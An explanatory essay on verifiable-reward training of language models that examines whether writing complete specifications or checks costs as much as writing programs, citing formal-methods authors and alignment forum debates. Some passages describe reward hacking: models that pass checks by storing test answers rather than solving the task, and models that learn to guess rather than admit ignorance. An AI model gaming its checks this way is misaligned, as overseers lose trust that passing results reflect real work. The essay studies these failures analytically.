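# Verifiable rewards and the cost of specifying behaviour

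## Checkable rewards and the argument that they only move the work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a method of training AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. The method suits work that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that comes with tests. A reward is verifiable if an automatic check of the output computes it, without a model of human preferences. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the method in nearly the same way in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The verifier, which judges outputs during training, can be a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model, though a person's verdict does not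 count as a verifiable reward.

### How the training works

Some questions have a single right answer, such as how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The training set stores this question with its answer, 114. The model produces text with some randomness, so it can write eight different solutions to the same question, each ending with a number in an agreed place. A short program compares each of those numbers with 114.

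Suppose two of the eight match and score 1. The other six score 0, perhaps because they arrive at 142 by not subtracting the multiples of 35. The average score is 0.25. In one common family of algorithms, the trainer subtracts that average from every score, so the correct solutions get +0.75 and the incorrect ones get −0.25. The trainer then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the two correct solutions a little more probable and the other six a little less. The trainer repeats this for many thousands of questions.

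This check doesn't assess the reasoning, so a solution that reaches 114 through two errors that cancel out earns the same +0.75 as a sound one. If all eight solutions get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails.

For a coding task, only the check changes. Suppose the task is to write a function that removes repeated names from a guest list. The model writes several versions, and the trainer runs each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do any damage. The trainer tests each version on three lists: one with a repeated name, one with no repeats, and one that is empty. Somebody has already decided what the correct output is for each list. A version scores 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise.

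None of those tests happens to include both "Ann Lee" and "ann lee". One version of the function treats them as the same guest, another as two people, and both versions score 1. What does training do about the difference? Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, as Tu and colleagues note, and with that penalty the answer has an exact form. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, r(y) for the reward, and β for the weight of the penalty. The ideal trained model then gives y a probability

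π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If β is 0.1, the odds of a passing output against a failing one rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds between two outputs with the same reward do not change. So if four in five of the starting model's passing versions merged the two spellings, four in five of the ideal trained model's will too. Real training only approximates this ideal. Raising the probability of one text also shifts the probability of similar texts, so training can also change habits that the check never scored.

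Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the older and still common alternative to automatic checks. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. The predictions then serve as the reward. This works for tasks that no program can check, like getting the tone of a letter right. But the reward is an estimate of what people would like, so a model can learn to produce answers that the estimate overrates. An automatic check gives the same result every time and takes few resources to run, but it covers only what its author wrote into it. Developers often combine the two, using a check for whatever a program can settle, such as whether the tests pass or the file has the right format, and a second model's score for the rest.

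Tu and colleagues call training on verifiable rewards a leading way to improve language models on mathematics and code. By 2026 developers were using it and related kinds of reinforcement learning on a very large scale. The models train in environments, each of which packages a task with the tools the model may use and the code that scores the result. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its coding model Qwen3-Coder with 20,000 environments running in parallel, and the Chinese company MiniMax trained M2.5 across hundreds of thousands. The Qwen team attributes most of Qwen3.5's post-training gain over Qwen3 to a wider and harder range of such tasks. Public catalogues offer thousands of ready-made environments.

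### Four premises and a conclusion

Somebody has to write a specification of which behaviours each of those environments will accept. It can be a stored answer, a set of tests or a formula in logic. A complete specification fixes every behaviour that a user could observe. The argument that verifiable rewards do not save labour has four premises.

1. The need premise: training rewards only what a check can tell apart from the alternatives.
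2. The cost premise: a check that fixes the whole behaviour of a system costs about as much as building the system.
3. The completeness premise: a check that fixes less than the whole does not yield the behaviour wanted.
4. The payment premise: people must do the specifying, and do it anew for each system.

If all four are true, verifiable rewards move effort from building to specifying and save none of it.

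Suppose a team would need 100 days to write a program by hand. If the argument is right, the team must instead write a complete check, which also takes about 100 days, and the next program will need a new check that takes another 100. The team saves no time, and it also has to pay for the computers.

If the cost premise is false and the complete check takes 10 days, the team saves 90 days. It saves the same amount if the completeness premise is false and 10 days' worth of tests is enough to get a program the team is happy with. A complete check might still take 100 days, but nobody has to write one. The payment premise can fail in two ways. A model might draft the check and leave people 10 days of corrections, or one 100-day check might serve 20 programs, which works out to 5 days each. In both cases the check still takes as much work as the argument claims, but people do far less of it per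 program.

The need premise supports the argument indirectly, because the completeness premise depends on it. If training could favour a right program over a wrong one when the check scores both alike, a crude check might be enough, and the completeness premise would be false. But the need premise can be true while the completeness premise is false, because a model may already do well on whatever the reward ignores. With the guest-list function, for example, the reward has no bearing on the two spellings, so the trained model handles them as the starting model did, which may be exactly what the host wants. The argument needs all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false.

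The word "system" in the fourth premise also needs some care. A laboratory that trains on the guest-list task wants a model that will write other functions, for which nobody has prepared tests. It doesn't need the guest-list function itself, which a programmer could write in minutes. Adding up the work of writing checks task by task gives about the right total if the model improves only on tasks close to those with checks, but the wrong total if the check on one task improves the model's work on a thousand others.

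The need premise has some support, because training with verifiable rewards may make a model less willing to admit ignorance. A check that compares the final answer with a stored one gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally tuned model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, left 480 items unanswered on a set of factual questions. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made from the same base model with heavy use of verifiable rewards, left 81 unanswered. On the questions both models attempted, R1 was right 34.6 percent of the time and V3 27.5 percent, but R1's accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted.

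That is the pattern we would expect if the need premise is true, although the comparison does not isolate the cause. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 102 after training on worked examples from R1, with no reward, and Tu and colleagues stress that such side effects are not unique to verifiable rewards. Their remedy is to build rewards from several components, one of which scores whether the model declines to answer at the right times. This may well work, but somebody then has to specify that component too, which is the kind of added work the argument is about.

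### The argument in the alignment debate

Two comments on LessWrong state the cost premise most plainly, in almost the same terms. LessWrong is a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both comments are part of a wider dispute over whether checking work is easier than producing it.

One version of this argument appears in a comment on Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains a disagreement with a colleague, Paul Christiano. The commenter imagines building an app and hiring a contractor for one part of it, who sends back a large piece of C code. The customer needs to know whether the code does what they want and whether it is free of security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a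 specification, are meant to settle both questions. In practice, the commenter says, stating what the customer wants in the tool's language is "as-much-or-more-work as writing the code would be". The commenter adds that customers often do not understand what they want well enough to state it formally, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions built into the verifier.

The other comment comes from a separate discussion about whether a person without expertise can recognise good work. Its author argues that making sure a program has no bugs is not reliably easier than writing a correct program, particularly when a poor programmer wrote it. The author then says that the basic reason nobody uses formal verification is that writing a specification takes as much work as writing the code. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, since engineers have formally verified a few compilers and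 operating-system kernels, but most software is not formally verified.

Neither comment gives a figure or names a project, so they count as reports of experience. They also concern a customer who wants assurance about one finished program, and they don't mention training. A customer who needs a proof that the code is right for every possible input has to state what "right" means for all of them, while a trainer who runs three tests on a guest-list function has stated it for only three inputs. The comments therefore support the cost premise and leave the other premises open.

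Programmers outside the alignment debate hold the cost premise too. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, states the claim in its title. It addresses advocates of agentic coding, in which an AI model writes and runs code with little supervision. These advocates say they can now generate programs purely from specification documents, and the first misconception the post attributes to them is that such documents are simpler than the code. The specification here instructs a model that is already trained, whereas a reward is used to train one. The argument still applies to rewards, and it has the same gap in both settings, because a short document is enough if the model fills in what the document omits in a way the user accepts.

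A commenter under Wentworth's post argues for the completeness premise. The commenter grants that almost any product has some desirable properties that are easy to verify, and that a buyer can easily get someone else to make a product with those properties, but argues that they rarely include everything the buyer cares about. For example, a desk and chair can seem fine but leave the user with a sore neck hours later, for reasons that take some examination to find. The commenter extends this argument to AI systems, alignment research and plans.

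Others in the thread disagreed. One objected that even if some properties are hard to verify, it doesn't follow that most of the important ones are. The response was that, where AI might threaten human survival, a single property is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it and nobody can readily check it. Another participant pointed out that shoppers never have time to find every flaw, and that a purchase can improve their lives even if it is far from the best available. The two sides have different stakes in mind. For a product whose hidden flaws make its owner only a little less comfortable, an incomplete check is good enough, and the completeness premise is false. The premise is much more plausible for a system in which one missed property ruins everything else.

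The next four sections examine the cost premise. They begin with what a complete specification would have to contain, which also defines the need premise exactly, and then compare the theory of checking a single answer with that of checking a whole program. Next comes the practical record of what formal specifications have cost and what it takes to write tests and find the expected answers for them. Training experiments then test the completeness premise, first through what models learn from an incomplete check and then through reward hacking, where a model earns the reward by passing the check without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is also the most direct test of the need premise. The payment premise depends on whether models can write specifications themselves and on how many systems one specification can serve. All four premises must be examined before we can estimate how much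 of the work moves and how much disappears.

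## What it takes to specify a behaviour completely

The cost premise concerns a check that completely specifies a system's behaviour. To assess that premise, we first need to know what such a check would have to contain and whether the person who wants the system needs all of it.

### Specifications as sets of programs

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne imagines a business person who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A command-line script, a phone app and a large commercial web service would all meet that request, but the business person would be unhappy with most of them. The business person then adds that it should be a text box on a website. This rules out the script and the app, but the answer could still appear in a second box or in a pop-up, and the programmer could still count a mile as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres.

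A specification, on this view, corresponds to a set: all the programs that meet it. A more detailed request picks out a smaller set. If every program that meets the new request also meets the old one, the new request refines the old one. Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, gives the formal version. A specification language consists of the sentences one can write in it, the objects those sentences can describe, and a relation that settles which objects satisfy which sentences. For a sentence s about programs, the set is

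[s] = { p : program p satisfies s }

and s₂ refines s₁ when [s₂] is a subset of [s₁]. Refinement can also go wrong. Two requirements that contradict each other leave the set empty, and then no builder can succeed.

A test suite is a specification in the same sense, since it picks out the set of programs that pass it.

All programs that satisfy a complete specification behave identically as far as a user can tell, though they can differ internally. Wing's example is a program that stores a collection of items whose order has no meaning. A specification that requires the program to track the order in which items arrived constrains something no user can observe, and it pushes the programmer towards some designs for no benefit. A complete specification can omit such details, but it must cover everything a user could notice, which may include how fast the program runs.

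A specification is sufficient, even if it is incomplete, when any program that meets it would satisfy the person who asked. The request for a text box on a website is incomplete because the three conversion factors give visibly different results for a trip of 100 miles, namely 160, 161 and 160.9 kilometres. It may be sufficient if the business person only wants a rough idea of distances. The same request is only partial for somebody who calibrates odometers, because it admits programs that this customer would reject. So we can't tell whether a specification is sufficient from its wording alone, without knowing who is asking and what for.

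Wing considers incomplete specifications normal. The people who write them may want to leave the programmer some freedom, can't foresee every situation in which the system will run, and usually work by gradual revision. She advises that any gap be intentional.

Under these definitions, the need premise is that if a check gives 1 to every program in a set S and 0 to every other program, the reward cannot favour one member of S over another. For the ideal trained model, this follows from the formula in the previous section.

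### Ten bits and a sorted list

A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Each input can have either of two outputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, a number with 309 digits. Suppose we want the one that returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 otherwise.

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that take ten bits and return one bit. Each test gives the correct output for one of the 1,024 possible inputs, which halves the number of functions that remain. After 1,000 different tests, 2²⁴ functions are left, or nearly 17 million, and after 1,023 there are still two, which differ on the last input. Tests alone therefore specify the function only when they cover every input, whereas the sentence "output 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise" specifies one completely. For larger inputs, testing every case is impractical. A function that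 adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

The short line exists only because this function follows a simple rule. In any fixed notation there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these functions can have a description that short. A function picked at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than its full table of answers, and for such functions the cost premise is true. But people usually want a function that does something they could explain, rather than one picked at random.

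The example has a weakness as an argument against the cost premise, though, because a programmer can also implement the rule in one line, by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by two. The example shows that a rule can take far less work to write than a list of tests, but not that it takes less work than the program.

Sorting is a better case for that. Kowalski (1984), in *The relation between logic programming and logic specification*, specifies it with two clauses:

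1. The output is in order.
2. The output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements, each the same number of times.

For lists of numbers these clauses fix the output completely, whatever the length of the list, and every correct sorting method belongs to the set. (For a guest list sorted by surname they don't quite, because two guests called Lee could come out in either order. Most hosts wouldn't mind.)

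If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list is in order, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. If it requires only that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that returns its input unchanged passes. Kowalski points out that nothing in the form of a specification marks it as partial. A definition of "in order" is complete if the task is to recognise ordered lists, but partial if the task is to sort. Reading the definition more closely won't reveal what is missing, because that depends on what somebody wanted the program to do.

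Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), an earlier piece by Wayne, has a similar example about finding the largest number in a list. One test expects the answer 3 for the list 1, 3, 2. A function that strips off minus signs before comparing passes this test, but it returns 5 for the list −5, 2, which doesn't contain 5. Wayne's rule is that the answer must belong to the set of numbers and no member of the set may be larger than the answer. This rules out every function that gets a non-empty set wrong, including the faulty one. Wayne is a specialist and any beginner can write this function, but he admits in a footnote that his one-line rule doesn't settle what should happen when the set is empty.

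### Whether a precise specification is already code

Kowalski concluded from examples like sorting that a program differs from a complete specification only in being more efficient. A computer can run his two clauses by generating permutations of the input until it finds one that is in order. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, makes the sorting specification executable in this way and acknowledges that the result is a well-known slow algorithm. Ten different numbers have about 3.6 million permutations, but twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, which a computer checking a billion a second would need 77 years to go through.

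If Kowalski is right, a machine can execute a complete specification, and in that sense the specification is code. But this supports the cost premise less than it seems to, because nobody would use the slow program. Much of the work in a practical sorting routine goes into making it fast, and the two clauses include none of that work. A commenter on the Haskell for all post gives a much larger example, the JavaScript specification, which is detailed enough that several projects try to derive a working interpreter from it. It describes certain data structures as plain lists but requires them to perform better than plain lists can, and it leaves out garbage collection, the recovery of memory a program no longer needs. The commenter concludes that the specification is simpler than a production engine, and that nobody could get close to deriving such an engine from it.

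Other writers doubted that specifications and programs were even as close as Kowalski thought. Fuchs was replying to Hayes and Jones, who had argued in 1989 that making a specification executable limits what it can express and tempts programmers to copy its structure. Paulson and Smith, in *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions*, show that a true description may still need a good deal of work before it computes anything. They start from the true statement that X is a natural number exactly when X + 1 is. They then apply the kind of rules used to turn specifications into programs, and derive a program that never identifies any number, because checking one number always requires checking another.

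People who claim that a precise specification of ordinary software is code usually argue from the number of details it must contain. *Spolsky (and Usdin and Piez) on specs* quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who told an audience at Yale that a specification complete enough to generate a program is as hard to write as the program, since it has just as many details. In a March 2026 post on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez tries to show this with a real project.

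Her example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that watches a team's task board and assigns an AI coding agent to each open task. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited readers to have their own agents build the program from it. Gonzalez argues that much of the document is effectively code. It lists the fields of the program's records with their types. It gives a formula for the wait before retrying a failed task, which starts at ten seconds and doubles with each failure, up to a default limit of five minutes. One section repeats the configuration settings, with a note that this is meant to help a coding agent, and another gives the start-up procedure in pseudocode. Even with this much detail, the specification is only one sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation in the programming language Elixir.

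Gonzalez then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. Once the error messages had stopped, she tested the program by asking it to create an empty repository, but the agent it launched kept running without making progress. A longer specification might help, but she thinks it would soon be almost as long as the code. She concludes that people who generate code from documents can only "transmute" the labor of coding into another form that demands the same precision.

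The pseudocode is good evidence for part of her claim, because whoever produced the document evidently thought that prose alone would not be enough in places. The figure of one sixth fits the claim less well, since it means that most of the implementation's bulk had no counterpart in the specification. A commenter on the Haskell for all post counted 3,388 lines of Markdown, the format of the document, against 16,063 lines of Elixir, which is closer to a fifth. Neither ratio measures labour, because a page of careful rules can take longer to write than a page of routine code. The measurements of formal specifications discussed later have the same problem.

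The failed build is harder to interpret. If the Haskell program broke the rules in the document, the specification might still have been good. If it obeyed every rule and still didn't work, the specification was partial. Gonzalez doesn't separate these cases. Her other example is YAML, a widely used configuration file format. It has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance test suite, and she says that most implementations still fail to conform fully. These failures show that people and machines make mistakes with long specifications, which is a real drawback, but not that the specification needed more detail.

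OpenAI's account is much more favourable. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, published six weeks after Gonzalez's post, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, built the Elixir version in one attempt. They then had it build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and say it succeeded every time. They don't say what counted as success, and they kept revising the specification, so Gonzalez may have used a different version. They also know the product better than outsiders do and have an interest in its reputation. Still, the same approach apparently worked with another builder and perhaps a better document, so her single trial can't show that it must fail.

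The five extra versions were also meant to find ambiguities. When two programs meet a specification but behave differently, the specification allows both behaviours, and someone can then decide whether the difference matters without having had to foresee it. Some gaps in Symphony's specification are deliberate. It leaves each implementer to decide where log messages should go and which actions need a person's approval, both of which a complete specification would have to settle.

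Gonzalez explains why precision is unavoidable using an argument from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) responds to the hope that instructing machines in ordinary language would shift work from people to machines. He argues that an interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across the interface also takes work. A badly chosen interface can add work on both sides, so engineers had come to prefer narrow interfaces, which allow only a small range of well-defined messages.

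His evidence is the history of mathematics. He says Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and he credits the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole with making the modern civilised world possible. Formal symbols follow a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to notice in prose. He guesses that if people had been able to address computers only in their native languages, they might have taken a few thousand years to develop a usable formal system.

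In his essay, Dijkstra argues for symbols over prose and never mentions specifications. The two sorting clauses are easy to write in formal logic, so they meet his demand for precision while being much shorter than a fast sorting program. The commenter on the Haskell for all post who counted Symphony's lines also quotes Dijkstra as saying that a solid product consists of a program, a functional specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Listing them separately would make little sense if he thought the specification was the program. At the end of the essay, he suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. Such machines now exist and a great many people use them, but his point about interfaces still applies, because somebody has to do the work each time a misunderstood request needs correcting.

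### Sufficiency and good faith

Gonzalez describes her post as an expansion of a comic strip, and Wayne disagrees with a strip that makes the same claim. He argues that code is only one of the programs that could satisfy a specification, so the code and the specification are different things as long as other programs would satisfy it too. The writer can stop refining the specification once any program that satisfies it would do, which can be long before the specification is complete. Spolsky's count of details leaves out that a specification has to settle only the details the customer cares about, while the program must settle all of them.

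Wayne agrees with the comic strip that programmers would still have jobs if machines generated all the code, because somebody would have to write the specifications, and people who don't program seem unable to write them in formal languages. He considers Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people write specifications, a failure.

Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, estimates in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (Communications of the ACM) that a couple of sentences can adequately specify 95 percent of the code that programmers write. One of his own programs had to lay out formulas the way their author intended. No one can specify that intention precisely, he says, so he wrote six alignment rules instead, which were much easier to understand and correct than 850 lines of code. The program sometimes gets the layout wrong, but he thinks it works much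 better than it would have without the rules.

Wayne's definition of "sufficient" requires only that any implementation "within reason" satisfy the customer, and a footnote explains that the builder has to make a good-faith attempt. This rules out a program that converts miles to kilometres but also mines cryptocurrency on the user's computer, even though it meets the literal request for a text box on a website that converts miles.

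The business person could add that the program must do nothing else. But a website does many other things, such as keeping logs and storing copies of pages so that they load faster, and the business person would have to say which of these are allowed. Hardly any short request is therefore sufficient if it has to rule out every unacceptable program that could be written. A request is sufficient for a particular builder if every program that this builder might actually write, and that meets the request, is acceptable. The same request can be sufficient for an honest, competent contractor but far too incomplete for a dishonest one. Competence matters too, because a well-meaning builder can misread what the customer left unsaid.

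In *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, Brooker (2025) argues that customers have always specified nearly all software in ordinary language, usually vaguely and incompletely. Programmers fill the gaps with common sense and knowledge of similar projects, and by asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. Once both sides agree on what a term means, they can use it to make later requests shorter. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, thinks language models can now take part in these conversations. But for programs whose exact results matter a great deal, especially when a wrong answer might go unnoticed, he recommends either formal languages or tools that restate a request precisely and ask the customer to confirm it.

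Gonzalez doubts that coding agents can fill gaps reliably. She writes that they are not mind readers, and that even a mind reader couldn't do much for someone whose own ideas are confused. Brooker would presumably agree about a single request, but he argues that customers work out what they want by seeing a version and objecting to it, so each round of correction is part of writing the specification.

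Brooker and Gonzalez both discuss already trained models. A model in training has fewer ways to find out what people want. A test suite can't answer questions such as whether "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" are the same guest. The trainer can inspect the results and improve the check before the next run. This slowly clarifies what is wanted, but it requires people to do more specifying, which is the work the payment premise refers to. Otherwise, the model has only its starting habits to go on. A language model's starting habits come largely from text and code that people wrote, mostly while trying to do a job properly.

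We can put a number on how far those habits would go in the ideal case. Let S be the outputs that pass the check and A the outputs that the person would accept. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough that failing outputs almost disappear, the share of acceptable outputs after training is

π₀(A and S) / π₀(S)

where π₀ is again the probability under the starting model. In other words, it is the fraction of the starting model's passing outputs that were already acceptable. Suppose a trainer checks a sorting function only for order and forgets the second clause. Of 1,000 attempts by the starting model, say, 600 sort correctly, 6 return an ordered list but drop repeated elements, and 394 fail the check. The ideal trained model then sorts correctly 99 percent of the time, even though the check would accept an empty list, because the starting model hardly ever writes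 a function that returns one.

A builder with no such habits can't infer anything about the untested inputs. If it treats all functions of ten bits as equally likely, testing 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs leaves it with a one in 17 million chance of getting the remaining 24 right. A preference for simple rules would greatly improve those odds, but it might not always identify the right rule. For example, the rules "the number of ones is odd" and "there is at least one 1" agree on the eleven inputs that contain at most one 1, but disagree on any input with two ones. A test suite made up of only those eleven inputs can't distinguish the two rules, and neither is obviously simpler.

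A contractor acting in good faith who notices a loophole won't exploit it, but a model's habits may only make exploiting it rare. On an easy task that is usually enough, because good solutions far outnumber bad ones among the outputs that pass. On a hard task, the bad ones can outnumber the good. Suppose a model solves a problem properly once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 it writes a program that merely stores the answers to the tests. Both kinds of program pass. Even if training doesn't change their relative odds, only one passing program in eleven solves the problem properly. A later section examines training runs in which models learned to seek out such loopholes.

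## Checking one answer and checking a whole program

The reward scores one output at a time, so the check only has to judge what the model has just produced, not everything it might do. If that output is a number, checking it is a far smaller job than specifying the behaviour of a whole system, and the cost premise seems to describe work that nobody needs to do. But if the output is a program, the check also has to account for how that program behaves.

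### One prime and a program that prints primes

Suppose a model is asked to name a prime number above a million and answers 1,000,003. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so a short program can divide 1,000,003 by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. None divides it evenly, so the answer is right. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the same program can check any other answer.

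Now suppose the task is to write a program that takes a whole number n, starting from 0, and always prints a prime. The model's program prints n² + n + 41. The trainer tries every input from 0 to 39 and gets a prime each time. For n = 40 the program prints 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Each test was as easy as the check on 1,000,003, but the task has infinitely many of them:

- for an answer y: is y prime?
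- for a program p: is p(n) prime for every n?

The specification is only a few words longer, but the work of checking whether an output meets it may have grown without limit. Writing a specification and checking outputs against it both take work, and the amounts can differ greatly.

How hard the second one is also depends on the program. Another program might start at n, test each number in turn and print the first prime it finds. It prints nothing it hasn't tested, and there is always a larger prime to find, so it is plainly correct. A third program adds up the divisors of n + 1, which I will call m, and prints 2 if the total is at most

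H + e^H · ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m,

and 4 otherwise. For m = 12 the divisors add up to 28 and the formula gives about 28.3, so the program prints 2. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the total stays within this bound for every m exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, about where a function called zeta equals zero, had been open since 1859. Until November 2026, nobody could have said for certain whether this short program always prints primes.

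The model being trained is also a program, which turns prompts into outputs. Training doesn't require checking it on every prompt, and no trainer does. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that did well on the training tasks also does well on others, and the result bears on the completeness premise.

### What NP and Rice's theorem imply

People who think checking is generally easier than producing often appeal to the theory of NP. Roughly, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, the number 83 is evidence that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without any evidence.

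Most theorists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, some questions have evidence that is quick to check, but no method can always answer them quickly. The problem was still open in late November 2026, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the solution of a related problem in algebra. The gap between checking and answering may be narrower than theorists had assumed. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that solving a standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case. A month later no human had confirmed this, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

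For a question in NP, checking can't be much harder than answering, because a checker with a fast way to answer could use it and ignore the evidence. But NP includes only questions whose evidence is easy to check, so the theory gives no reason to expect that an everyday task belongs there.

For a fast program restricted to inputs up to some fixed length, one failing input proves that the program is wrong, just as n = 40 disproves the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. There may be no comparably short proof that a program is right, since the obvious evidence is a table of every input with its output. "This program has a bug" is therefore a claim in the class NP, while "this program has no bugs" belongs to the mirror-image class co-NP, whose claims may have no short evidence.

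Rice's theorem covers programs with no limit on their inputs. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every such program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof for the property of always printing primes starts with any program Q and builds a new program from it. On input n, the new program runs Q for n steps, then prints 4 if Q has stopped and 7 if it hasn't. The new program always prints primes exactly when Q never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program always prints primes could therefore be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

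The theorem doesn't rule out checking the program that searches upwards for a prime. A checker can also reject every program it can't confirm, which produces false negatives but no false positives. Nor does the theorem concern the length of a specification, since "print a prime for every n" is one line, yet no checker can decide for every program whether it meets that specification. A trainer therefore can't write that line and rely on a universal checker. The trainer has to test a sample of the inputs or accept only programs that can be shown to be correct, for instance because they come with a proof.

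### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, ties checking directly to training. His law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
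2. A check takes at most a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

Many popular benchmarks lack the fifth, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score anyway.

Wei notes that checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. In his most extreme example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing it on a general population would take years.

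How checking compares with doing matters less than Wei's title suggests. A computer can calculate or check the 900-digit sum almost instantly, so the sum would make a good training task even though checking it is no easier than doing it. The diet doesn't work as a training task because checking it takes years, however long it took to propose. The five conditions concern how good each check is and how little effort it takes in absolute terms, and they leave out the work of preparing it.

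The cost premise is about that preparation. Wei says people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or test cases "with ample coverage" for a coding problem. Once the answer key exists, it can be used to score a million attempts. But somebody has to solve the problems first, and for a program, "ample" doesn't specify how many inputs are enough.

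His example of a website like Instagram has the same weakness. He says a team of engineers needs years to write the code, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson can see whether photos load, but a few minutes of clicking won't show whether a stranger can read somebody's private messages, because that depends on how the site responds to every request anyone might send.

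The law is strongest when people want only the output being checked. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A checker needs to confirm that the 11 fit inside without overlapping, and then measure the outer one. It doesn't matter whether the method would work for 12, because people only want this one arrangement. For problems like this the cost premise is false, since a page of geometry is enough to check the result of a search that experts had failed at.

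### Wentworth and Christiano on work that someone else has done

Wentworth and Christiano, the alignment researchers whose disagreement came up earlier, argued about these issues online. Wentworth pointed out that if checking is easier than producing only within NP, then it is easier only for problems whose solutions are easy to check, which is a much less impressive claim. He gave an example of a task where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

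Christiano replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and he can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, so in practice the customer would ask for a taller pile. A customer who can't tell whether a program halts can likewise ask for one where the answer is obvious.

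This reply applies well to training, where a trainer can give 0 to any program that the checker can't confirm. Most websites do something similar, as another participant observed. They don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler notation that excludes the dangerous possibilities. The method rejects some good work, and a model that never produces anything the checker can confirm learns nothing. But a trainer who can accept these losses can still use it, since the halting example refutes little more than the claim that checking is always easier.

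Wentworth argued that checking is hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, especially when an adversary is looking for work that will fool both the checker and the person who produced it. He thought borderline cases were beside the point. Reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he expected almost nobody would feel competent to review. He also suspected that the everyday examples were a biased sample, because people tend to outsource the jobs that are easiest to describe and judge. A problem nobody can write down clearly seldom becomes a contract, so it seldom appears among the success stories.

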